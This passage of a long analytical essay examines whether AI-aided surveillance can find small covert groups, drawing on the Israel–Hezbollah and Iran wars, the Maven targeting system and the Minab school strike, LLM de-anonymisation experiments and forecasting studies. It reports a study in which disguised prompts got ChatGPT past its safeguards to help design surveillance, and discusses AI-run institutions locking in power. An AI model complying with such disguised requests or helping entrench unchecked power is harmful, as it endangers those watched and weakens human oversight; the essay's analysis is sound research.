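Hezbollah had changed how it fought. Tal Beeri of the Alma Research Center, an Israeli institute, writes in *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat* (2026) that the group was adapting its structure and plans to its losses. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Hezbollah's small attack drones restricted Israeli movement in southern Lebanon and made many units operate at night, but doubts that they could force an Israeli withdrawal.

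The new structure also had drawbacks. Lebanese security officials told Reuters that fighting in small units left some fighters isolated against Israel's drones and remote-controlled vehicles, and that Hezbollah's command broke down in key battles. Hezbollah denies this. The IRA faced the same trade-off between secrecy and coordination, but Hezbollah's units were trying to hold ground against an army.

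Estimates of Hezbollah's recovery vary widely. The Times of Israel reports that Iran has sent tens of millions of dollars for weapons and that Hezbollah has been buying explosives and building drones since fighting eased in June. American sources told a Saudi television channel that Hezbollah had regained about half of its military capability, IsraelInfo reported on 26 November. A senior Lebanese security source, quoted in Naharnet's *Hezbollah rebuilding defensive, not offensive, capabilities* (2026), called such claims deliberately exaggerated. None of these sources explains how to measure the share of capability regained, and all of them have reasons to skew their accounts.

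Hezbollah lost thousands of fighters, much of its arsenal and control of its heartland near the border, but it still has something like an army. Intelligence made the losses of September 2024 possible. Since then, Hezbollah has been kept weak mainly by ordinary military force, including Israeli troops in southern Lebanon.

### Iran in June 2025

In November 2024, 120 Israeli intelligence and air force officials met and listed more than 250 targets in Iran, including nuclear scientists, commanders, missile launchers and nuclear sites. A *Wall Street Journal* article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, based on interviews with 18 Israeli and American security officials, reports that the planners most feared that the people on the list would scatter. Israel therefore had to kill them almost simultaneously.

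An intelligence officer who helped select targets said that AI sifted through the large amounts of data Israel had collected, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). The officer's task was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time. Human spies also identified scientists and members of the Revolutionary Guards. This account shows AI speeding up work on people Israel already had reason to look for, but not discovering hidden people by itself.

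Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June 2025. It killed nine scientists at home according to To Vima, and eleven according to ProPublica. Israeli sources told ProPublica that planners had mapped the scientists' bedrooms. A strike on a bunker killed a group of senior commanders.

Accounts differ on how those commanders got there. ProPublica's sources say that Israel lured them with a fake message. To Vima reports that Israeli officers were alarmed to see Iran's air force leaders on the move and amazed when they gathered in one place. The two accounts may concern different meetings, but both come largely from officials who want to impress their enemies and protect their methods, so neither is a reliable guide to how much of the success was due to skill rather than luck.

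Three days later Israel found a secret meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Few people besides those attending knew the time and place. Iran International's *Israel tracked top Iranian officials by hacking bodyguards' phones* (2025) cites a former Iranian official who says that senior figures carried no phones but their guards and drivers did. L'Orient Today's *Israel targeted Iranian leaders in June by hacking bodyguards' phones* reports that the council was meeting about 30 metres under a mountain and that the bombs killed guards but none of the leaders.

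Israeli officials told ProPublica that the twelve-day war destroyed about half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80% of its launchers. Tamir Hayman, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, thought Iran would need at least one or two years to regain the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly. He added that the attack might make Iran more eager to have one.

### The killing of Ayatollah Khamenei

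On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli jets fired up to 30 precision munitions at the Tehran compound where Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, was meeting senior officials. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a *Financial Times* article published in the *Irish Times*, gives the fullest account of how Israel knew he was there.

Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, and one of them showed where the leaders' bodyguards parked their cars. Algorithms then helped compile files on the guards, including their addresses, working hours, routes to work and the officials they usually protected. This was a subject-based search, in which analysts knew which building mattered and followed the people who went in and out until their routines revealed the leaders' movements. On the day of the operation, Israel disrupted about a dozen nearby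 phone masts so that nobody could warn the guards.

The cameras and phones indicated that the meeting was going ahead. According to two people familiar with the operation, the CIA had more concrete evidence from a human source. So even in one of the most heavily monitored operations ever reported, the best evidence on the decisive question, whether the meeting would happen, seems to have come from an informer.

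Khamenei also hid much less than Nasrallah had. He worked from a known office and had spoken publicly about the possibility of being killed. He had two bunkers, and one interviewee said Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either. Israeli and American planners brought the attack forward because they expected the leaders to be much harder to find once a war started.

That fear was only partly justified. Scores of senior Iranian officials have died in the war since then, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. People who know they are being hunted can take precautions, but those running a government still have to meet and give orders.

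Nine months later Iran was still fighting under Khamenei's son. Tom O'Connor of *Newsweek* reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that it continued to strike American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. The campaign had killed leaders and destroyed much equipment without overthrowing the regime. This is weaker evidence than it seems against a dominant AI's ability to suppress resistance, because neither Israel nor the United States tried to occupy Iran, and both had voters and allies to consider.

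### Maven and the first thousand targets

US forces in the war relied on the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications, identifies possible targets and suggests which weapons to use. Anthropic's Claude, embedded in the system, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that people still decided whether to fire.

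American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. These numbers measure how fast the military could process targets, not how well it could find hidden ones. Reed Albergotti explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that American analysts had spent decades compiling lists of fixed sites in Iran, so finding those sites took little new work.

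Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was roughly 60%, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the outlet that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By then the United States could hit almost anything it could find, but many of the important forces were mobile, underground or easy to replace.

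### The school at Minab

One of the targets on the first day was a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Other counts are as high as 175.

The school stood less than 100 metres from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Central Command nevertheless used old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency that did not show a school.

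In 2019 an American analyst recorded that the site had changed, but did so in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Investigators found that Central Command's staff had relied heavily on Maven, apparently expecting it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources also blamed people rather than AI. They thought a system that compared satellite images or searched the internet could have prevented the strike. After the attack, Palantir built tools to recheck old intelligence for inconsistencies, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. The Pentagon had not published its findings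 by late November.

Palantir may well be right that Maven worked as designed, but that is consistent with the investigators' reported criticism. Staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir says it was never meant to perform, and the pace of the campaign left people little time to do the check themselves. Even if 99% of the 13,000 targets had been correct, 130 would have been wrong. The crucial information was already on file, as it was in the German search for the National Socialist Underground.

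The school in Minab was also easier to identify than a covert group would be. The building was fixed, visible from space and advertised as a school, and nobody was trying to deceive the Americans about it.

### Large organisations and groups of ten

In these campaigns, Israeli analysts could start their search from things that a closed group of ten people can do without. Hezbollah had suppliers, salaries, missile stores, seats in parliament and a leader whose face everyone in Lebanon knew. Iran's leaders had offices and drivers.

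A foreign agency can also find an informant more easily in a large organisation. Suppose one member in 1,000 would sell information if approached. An organisation of 30,000 would contain about 30 such people, while a group of ten would have about a 1% chance of containing one. The agency would also have to learn that the small group existed before it could approach anyone in it.

The pager operation worked because Hezbollah bought thousands of devices and gave them to its own members. To do the same to ten unknown people who bought their phones in ordinary shops, the Mossad would have had to put explosives in the general public's phones. A government could put monitoring software in everyone's phone, since that would be much less destructive than explosives, but it would still have to search the whole population for those ten people.

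Large organisations are easier to hurt than small groups, but they can survive heavier losses. Hezbollah lost Nasrallah and thousands of fighters and still started another war seventeen months later. A group of ten has no such reserves, and its members usually know one another, so finding one of them can be enough to end the group, as it was with 17 November in Greece.

### Covert teams inside Iran and Russia

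The June 2025 war also provides one of the best examples of covert groups succeeding against a police state. When Israel attacked, teams working for the Mossad were already inside Iran with drones and missiles. ProPublica reports two groups of 14 teams each, with four to six members per team, or roughly 140 people. In a country of 90 million, that is about one person in 640,000, or about a sixth of the base rate in the example of 3,000 plotters among 300 million.

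The members were Iranians or citizens of other countries, not Israelis. ProPublica describes one team leader, known only as S.T., whom Iran's Basij militia had arrested and tortured when he was a student. He agreed to work for Israel because he was angry about this and because the Mossad offered medical treatment for a relative. A file on S.T. would not have singled him out, since Iran has arrested and abused many students who never joined a foreign commando team.

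The teams' main task was to destroy air defences and missile launchers at the start of the war. A senior Israeli official said the teams destroyed every anti-aircraft battery the air force had assigned to them, while Iranian media said they missed their targets and fled. Israel's air force flew over Iran for the rest of the war without losing a piloted aircraft, which fits the Israeli version better. Iranian police found several vehicles loaded with small drones, but only after the attack had begun.

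Iran executes people for spying, and its security services had spent decades looking for Israeli agents, yet they failed to uncover this plan in time. If each of the 140 members had an independent 1% chance of exposure before the attack, there would have been only about a one in four chance that all of them stayed hidden. It is not publicly known whether Iran caught any of them, and a captured member could have revealed only what he knew about his own team.

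State backing explains much of this. The Mossad trained the teams for about five months outside Iran, tested their loyalty with lie detectors, paid them, gave them their targets and arranged for unwitting truck drivers to bring in the parts. A few Iranians with a grievance could not have done any of that for themselves. But foreign sponsorship leaves traces, such as trips abroad, contact with handlers and tons of imported equipment. Iran had more chances to notice these teams than it would have had to notice ten friends who never left Tehran.

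Some of these teams fail, even in Lebanon, where the state is far weaker than Iran's. In October 2025 Lebanese security officials said they had broken up a network planning bombings for the Mossad, including an attack on a ceremony marking the anniversary of Nasrallah's death. Lebanon charged seven people, and it has convicted about 50 alleged spies since the 2024 war, according to Sewell and Abou Aljoud. Such failures get less attention than spectacular successes, so the Iranian case may make covert teams look safer than they are.

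Ukraine carried out a similar operation in Russia on 1 June 2025, launching drones from lorries parked near several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukrainian officials said the attack destroyed or damaged nearly a third of Russia's strategic bombers, as Euronews reports. American officials put the damage much lower, at about 20 aircraft hit and ten destroyed. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare.

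Russia monitors telephone and internet traffic and uses facial recognition in its big cities. Its security service also had strong reason to look for Ukrainian agents, because the war with Ukraine was in its fourth year, but it missed the preparations. Most of what is known about the preparations comes from Ukraine. As in Iran, a state had supplied the money, the technology and the plan.

### Cameras that worked for the other side

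Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, and cameras in the metro use facial recognition to identify women without headscarves. In *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (2026), Dake Kang and Sam Mednick of the Associated Press describe how the network exposed Iran's own leaders to Israel.

Israel used cameras at Tehran's intersections to help kill Khamenei in February 2026. Iran had had plenty of warning that the city's cameras could be hacked. Hackers leaked footage from a Tehran prison in 2021, and another group claimed in 2022 to have broken into more than 5,000 cameras around the city. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament, said publicly that all the cameras at Tehran's intersections were in Israel's hands.

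AI made the stolen footage much more useful. Hackers could already get into cameras, but people had to watch the video to find anyone. Software can now search it for a person or a car almost immediately. Hamas also hacked cameras in southern Israel to watch army patrols before its October 2023 attack, according to Israeli media. Iran tried to do the same in June 2025 to see where its missiles had landed, according to Israeli officials cited in The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*.

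The evidence about Khamenei comes from a few anonymous sources, and Netanyahu's office did not answer the Associated Press's questions. Intelligence officials might also exaggerate the role of cameras to protect a human informer. But two news organisations obtained similar accounts, and the earlier leaks show that the network was insecure.

The cameras seem to have been more useful for finding Iran's rulers than the covert teams preparing to attack them. The rulers' faces, guards and workplaces were known in advance, so a camera outside the right building could reveal a great deal. The teams' members were strangers, so footage of them walking down a street would not have distinguished them from other pedestrians.

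A hacked surveillance system is a serious danger to a government with a capable foreign enemy. A dominant AI would by definition have no rival of that kind, and it could protect its network much better than Iran, which has relied on pirated software and outdated equipment because of sanctions. It might also have no single leader to kill. Iran's experience matters more for the years before anyone becomes dominant, when each new camera is another one a rival could hack. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told Kang and Mednick that one disloyal insider can compromise even a network sealed off from the internet. A system that still depends on human technicians would therefore have to watch them closely too.

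## Experiments on what AI can infer about individuals

The cameras Israel hacked worked against people whose faces and workplaces it already knew. Experiments better show what AI can work out about strangers, because researchers can hide the answer and check how often a system finds it. By late 2026 AI had become far better at identifying who wrote anonymous text, but its forecasts of what individuals will do had improved much less.

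### Matching anonymous accounts to names

De-anonymisation means working out who is behind an anonymous account or record. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers.

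In one test, an AI agent with web search tried to identify 338 users, each from a summary of what they had written. It named 226 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours.

Another test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model first summarised what each person had revealed about their life. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people had similar numbers, and picked the 100 closest accounts for each profile. A model then chose the best of these or rejected them all, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the accepted matches were right, the system found 45% of the people. Without the two final steps,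 it found 4%. An older method, which compared fixed attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

Results get worse as the pool grows, because more people in it resemble the target. The table gives the share of people found when 90% of proposed matches were right.

| Accounts to search | People found |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | about 45% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | about 27% |

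The decline is slow, although the last two rows are rough projections. How much a person has written matters more. In a test on people who discussed films in two parts of Reddit, the system matched 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In all these tests, the right answer was somewhere in the pool. Police with an anonymous account usually can't assume that. Lermen and colleagues therefore estimated the precision when only a share *π* of accounts have a match:

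$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here *d* is the share of matchable accounts that the system links to the right person, *w* is the share it links to the wrong person, and *f* is the share of unmatchable accounts that it links to somebody. This is the base-rate formula with a second kind of mistake added. On Reddit data, a simpler version of the system found about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision, even when only one account in 10,000 had a match.

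That last result is uncertain because the test was small. With matches so rare, 90% precision would require the system to wrongly link only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, and the test contained about 5,000 of them. Even if the system made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could still be six in 10,000, which would bring precision below 2%.

The people in these tests had also made little effort to hide. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify 1,250 professionals from anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that were consistent across repeated runs, but could not confirm them. They then generated 822 artificial interviews from details about real people with a public presence online, and the best models named 47% to 48% of them. The first experiment relied mainly on a small, cheap model, so the choice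 of people explains only part of the difference between the two results. But occupation clearly mattered. On average, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors and only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's employer, research topic and publications are online and together point to one person.

Language models have brought smaller gains on data that older methods could already handle. In 2006 Netflix released customers' film ratings without their names, and researchers matched some of them to public reviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with very few clues per person. AI agents identified 79% of the people, compared with 56% for a classical method.

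People who write nothing can still leave a trail through their phones. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that knowing where a person was at four different times is enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. This threatens a group that meets in person more than any analysis of writing does, provided its members carry phones and the watcher has some reason to look at them.

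### Recognising a writer from a single text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word excerpt from an unpublished draft, and it named her as the likeliest author. She reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that it also identified her as the author of a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It could not name friends of hers who had published little, but it sometimes named other people in the same circle. Such a mistake could give an investigator a useful lead or put an innocent friend under suspicion.

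The next version of the model refused such requests more often. It also never recognised the person who wrote the forum post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, whom Opus 4.7 had sometimes identified. Commenters had mixed results and could not tell whether the model had lost the ability or Anthropic had trained it not to answer.

Any loss was temporary. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models without web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for a model less than two months older.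 When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of at least 25% on recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time.

These models depend on the person's earlier writing being in their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by people it rated as unknown to it. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one about anthropology, perhaps because AI companies train on more text about programming.

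A government could fill some of these gaps with private messages. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested something similar, whether an AI company could recognise a known customer who came back through an anonymous service. Some anonymous users had no history with the company, so the right answer was often that the user matched no known customer.

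With general chatbot conversations, the software recognised up to about 10% of the known customers from at least one conversation, but it also wrongly matched 10% of the users it had no history for. If 100 of an anonymous service's 1,000 users were known customers, the company would recognise at most about ten of them and wrongly match 90 of the other users. In a test on programmers, the software recognised 50% to 75% of the known users, though there were only about 30 of them. Older records made matching harder in both cases.

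All of these methods need an anonymous text and some way to connect it to a known person.

### The Unabomber

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana, sent or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. They killed three people and injured 23. The FBI called him the Unabomber, and its task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff without identifying him.

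In 1995 Kaczynski demanded that newspapers publish his 35,000-word essay against industrial society, and the *Washington Post* printed it that September. Thousands of people suggested suspects. Kaczynski's brother David, whose wife had been the first to suspect Kaczynski, recognised his ideas and turns of phrase in the essay. Early in 1996 David gave the FBI some of his brother's older writing, and its analysts concluded that the same man had almost certainly written both. Agents arrested Kaczynski on 3 April.

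David only had to compare the essay with one person's writing, which he knew from private letters. A current language model with access only to public text would probably have failed to identify Kaczynski, because he had published little besides mathematics papers. But if the government had stored copies of everyone's letters, software could have compared the essay with all of them, and the results on Hacker News and Reddit suggest a fair chance that it would have shortlisted him.

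Software of this kind makes publishing much riskier for a covert group. 17 November sent out long statements for decades, and police with today's models could have compared them with the writing of every Greek radical of that generation. But a group that only wants to cause damage doesn't need to publish anything, and Kaczynski had been sending bombs for 17 years before he published his essay.

### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

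*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) examined whether a public chatbot would help someone build surveillance systems. The study put 110 requests to ChatGPT's free website between March and May 2026. Half were direct, and the other half used disguises such as fiction or a claim of official authority to get round the safeguards. A researcher read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

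| Type of request | Requests | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several methods | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Planning cameras, sensors and other equipment | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Inferring private characteristics | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Planning automated monitoring | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 8 (44%) |

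ChatGPT helped with 60% of the direct requests and 73% of the disguised ones. It helped most often when a request combined several methods, such as facial recognition and social scoring. Hussain interprets this as a failure to recognise that methods that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together.

That explanation is plausible, but the category had only 12 requests, and eight of them were disguised. If ChatGPT had been as willing to answer these as the other requests, there would have been about a 3% chance of it helping with at least 11 of the 12. One such result among seven categories is not very surprising. Hussain also chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT helps ordinary users.

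Nobody built the systems that ChatGPT described, so the study does not show what share of dangerous people they would detect or how many innocent people they would flag. Some of the answers may have been useless, and much of the information was probably available elsewhere.

A large state can build a surveillance system without ChatGPT's help, since it can hire engineers or run its own model. Chatbots that comply with such requests matter more for a small police force, a company or a stalker who could not otherwise build one.

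### Forecasting individual lives

The best-known test of whether data can predict a person's future is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a long-running study of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

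The organisers measured success with *R*², which is 0 if a forecast does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 if it is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used very different methods, yet their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families.

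The challenge had too few families to show what machine learning could do with a whole population's records. In a study published in December 2023, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues tested this on Danish registers covering about six million people, with dated entries on jobs, income, homes and health. Their system, life2vec, treated each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. It was better than earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

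Press reports put its accuracy at about 78% in a test group in which roughly half the people had died. Far fewer than half of people that age die within four years. If 1% did, and the system correctly classified 78% of both those who died and those who lived, only about 3.5% of the people it flagged would die. That could still help a doctor decide whom to examine, but it would not reliably identify who will die.

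Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they are made. In 2025 Moritz Gerstung and colleagues published Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health records of about 400,000 people in Britain to forecast more than 1,000 diseases. Given one person who would develop a disease and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the first about 76% of the time when forecasting the near future and about 70% when forecasting ten years ahead.

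Another approach is to give a language model a written account of a person's life. In 2025 Mark Verhagen, Salganik and colleagues turned Dutch population records into more than 100 million short biographies for this purpose. They showed that biographies could be produced at this scale, but did not show that language models could use them to make better forecasts.

Language models do better at predicting what people think. In a 2024 paper, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and asked a model to answer a standard survey as each person would. The model matched 69% of their answers. The people themselves matched 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model got fairly close to the practical limit. But Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a larger set of tests in 2025 and got much weaker results. Across 164 measures, the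 correlation between real people's answers and those of their simulated "twins" averaged about 0.2.

None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better, especially with long texts. But predicting violence is harder than any of the tasks in these studies, because death and low grades are more common than terrorism and everyone agrees on how to record them.

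### Forecasting where attacks will happen

In 2021 André Python and colleagues published a study that tried to forecast attacks by non-state groups worldwide. They divided the world into squares about 50 kilometres across and predicted whether each would have an attack in the following week. Their models combined past attacks with information such as population, geography and politics. The forecasts were accurate in regions where attacks were frequent, and the added information made them better than forecasts based on past attacks alone. The models' forecasts were poor in regions where attacks were rare.

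The models had fewer attacks to learn from in peaceful regions, and those attacks had less in common. In a war zone, a recent attack is a good predictor of the next one because the same armed group is still nearby, but a first attack in a quiet town has no earlier attack to predict it from.

A low base rate reduces precision here, as it does in searches for people. Suppose a model flags 80% of the squares that will have an attack and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one square in ten will have an attack, 64% of the model's warnings are right, but if only one in 10,000 will, fewer than 0.2% are.

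In a 2022 paper, Steven Krieg and colleagues tried to do better by using local news reports to predict whether an attack would occur in a particular US state on a particular day. In four of the five states with the most attacks, their best model ranked a day with an attack above a day without one at least two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. They said the small amount of data was one of the main limits.

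Forecasts like these can help a government decide where to send police or ambulances, but they do not identify the attackers. In Baghdad during its worst years, a forecast of an attack somewhere in the city the following week would nearly always have been right, but it would have been almost no help to the police in deciding whom to arrest.

### What predicts joining a violent group

Predicting who will join a covert group requires characteristics that distinguish future members from everyone else, and researchers disagree about what these are. In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with the Lebanese population. The fighters were slightly less likely to have been poor (28% against 33%) and more likely to have attended secondary school (47% against 38%), although many politicians have blamed poverty and lack of education for people joining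 such groups.

The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggested that armed groups can choose among volunteers and prefer competent ones. Poverty could therefore make more people volunteer even if the people a group accepts are better educated than average. Researchers cannot test this with data on members alone, and nobody keeps a list of rejected volunteers.

Others stress repression or discrimination against minorities. These conditions may help explain why one country has more violence than another, but they cannot be used to tell which of the millions of people in a persecuted minority will become violent. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists with higher education. But if engineers were ten times as likely as other people to join a violent group, and the usual chance was one in 100,000, only one engineer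 in 10,000 would join.

Personal ties are probably a better guide than personality. In *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), the psychiatrist Marc Sageman found that friendship and kinship had brought most of the jihadists he studied into the movement. His finding supports subject-based searches more than searches of a whole population for a personality type.

The records used for training also reflect political choices. Governments define terrorism differently, and the Xinjiang authorities counted ordinary religious practice as extremism. Software trained on lists of arrested people predicts whom the police will arrest, which may be a poor guide to who is dangerous.

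### Which errors better AI could remove

Statisticians divide a forecast's error into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 if a person carries out an attack and 0 if not, and let *X* be everything in that person's record. Let *p*(*X*) be the true share of people with that record who attack, and *q*(*X*) the model's estimate of it. The average squared error is then

$$E[(Y-q(X))^2] = E[p(X)(1-p(X))] + E[(p(X)-q(X))^2]$$

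The last term is learning error, which better models and more examples can reduce. The term before it is irreducible error, which remains even if the model makes the best possible use of the records. If 1,000 people have identical records and ten of them will attack, a perfect model gives each person a 1% risk but cannot identify the ten.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible with those records. In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study to learn why forecasts had failed. Some of the reasons were events that happened after the data were collected, and others were circumstances that the surveys had missed or measured badly. A microphone in every home would have recorded some of those circumstances, so this part of the error depends on how much a watcher is able and willing to collect.

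More recording cannot reveal a decision that someone has not yet made. The Wuxi attacker's failed exams and his anger about his pay may have been on file or in his messages, but many people have similar grievances and only a few become violent. Whether someone does can depend on a chance meeting or a quarrel the night before.

But a watcher could wait until someone starts to act on that decision instead of predicting it years ahead. The task is then closer to detection than prediction. As in Kaplan's model of hidden plots, this works much better against attacks that need long preparation than against those that need almost none, such as a stabbing with a kitchen knife.

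People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching, which changes *p*(*X*). A model trained on last year's plotters may look for habits that this year's plotters have dropped. In Wen and Li's tests, replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%. Some of the better models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcript errors and still identified the person.

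The people being watched also find it hard to adapt, because they rarely know which details give them away. Even a sensible precaution can backfire, as Hezbollah's switch from phones to pagers did.

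## The proposal that a dominant AI could watch everyone

Forecasts of individual lives failed partly because the records left out so much. A watcher could instead record nearly everything people say and do, and have AI examine all of it. Three well-known works describe such a system. One proposes it as a last defence against mass destruction, another describes it as a way for an AI-run institution to keep power for millions of years, and the third warns about dictators using it.

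### Bostrom's freedom tags

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts from the possibility that someone will invent a very easy way to cause mass destruction. His example is "easy nukes", an imaginary history in which making a nuclear bomb takes only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep people from getting the materials or keep the idea secret for long. Punishment would not deter everyone either. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the consequences for themselves.

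Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates what stopping those people might require. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, using details such as hand movements and nearby objects, and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer". The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. Encryption hides little, because the cameras record what people type and read. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately and does not claim the system would be desirable overall.

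The scheme assumes that governments run it and that other monitors stop the officers from abusing it. It also assumes that preparing an attack takes long enough, and looks different enough from ordinary life, for someone to intervene, which Bostrom says depends on the weapon. He thinks the worst cases would also require strong global governance, because a single country that refused to take part could shelter an attacker.

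### A loyal AI for every person

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask whether an institution run by AI could stay in power indefinitely. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They also assume that the institution is already dominant, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and wants to keep its power. These are very large assumptions, and the researchers argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it.

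The institution could assign one AI to watch each person constantly, which would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow everyone. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is much more surveillance than the institution would need. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

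This matters more for covert groups than any improvement in detection. Ten people could meet in secret, plot against the institution and even kill someone without threatening its rule. A rival power would need factories, energy and large numbers of computers, all of which are hard to hide. Rockets are also hard to hide, and escape would stop mattering once the institution controlled all the space anyone could reach. The institution could also keep copies of everything important around the world, so an attacker would have to cause destruction on a global scale.

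That leaves weapons of mass destruction as the main way a few hidden people could have a large effect. Cyberattacks are another, and the researchers are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power were concentrated in one system.

The researchers also consider the possibility that the AI systems would stay loyal only as long as they never encountered certain arguments. The institution might then have to stop people from inventing or spreading those arguments. This would be much harder than policing rockets, because one person can think up an argument alone and without equipment. The researchers think it unlikely that loyalty would be so fragile.

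### Pockets of disloyalty

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei worries about governments, above all China's. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He writes that such AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could do the same for spoken conversations if someone built or took over enough recording devices. It could then "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". He also imagines armed drones that follow every citizen.

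Amodei assumes that the rulers control the AI and that the population has nothing comparable. He thinks AI might be able to list people who disagree with the government but have never said so.

Opponents of a government are much easier to find than plotters because there are so many more of them. Suppose 30% of people oppose a government, and software correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. About 79% of the people it flagged would be opponents, but in a country of 100 million, it would flag 34 million people. That list would help a government intimidate its critics, but it would be almost useless for finding five people who were building a bomb.

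### Where the watchers would come from

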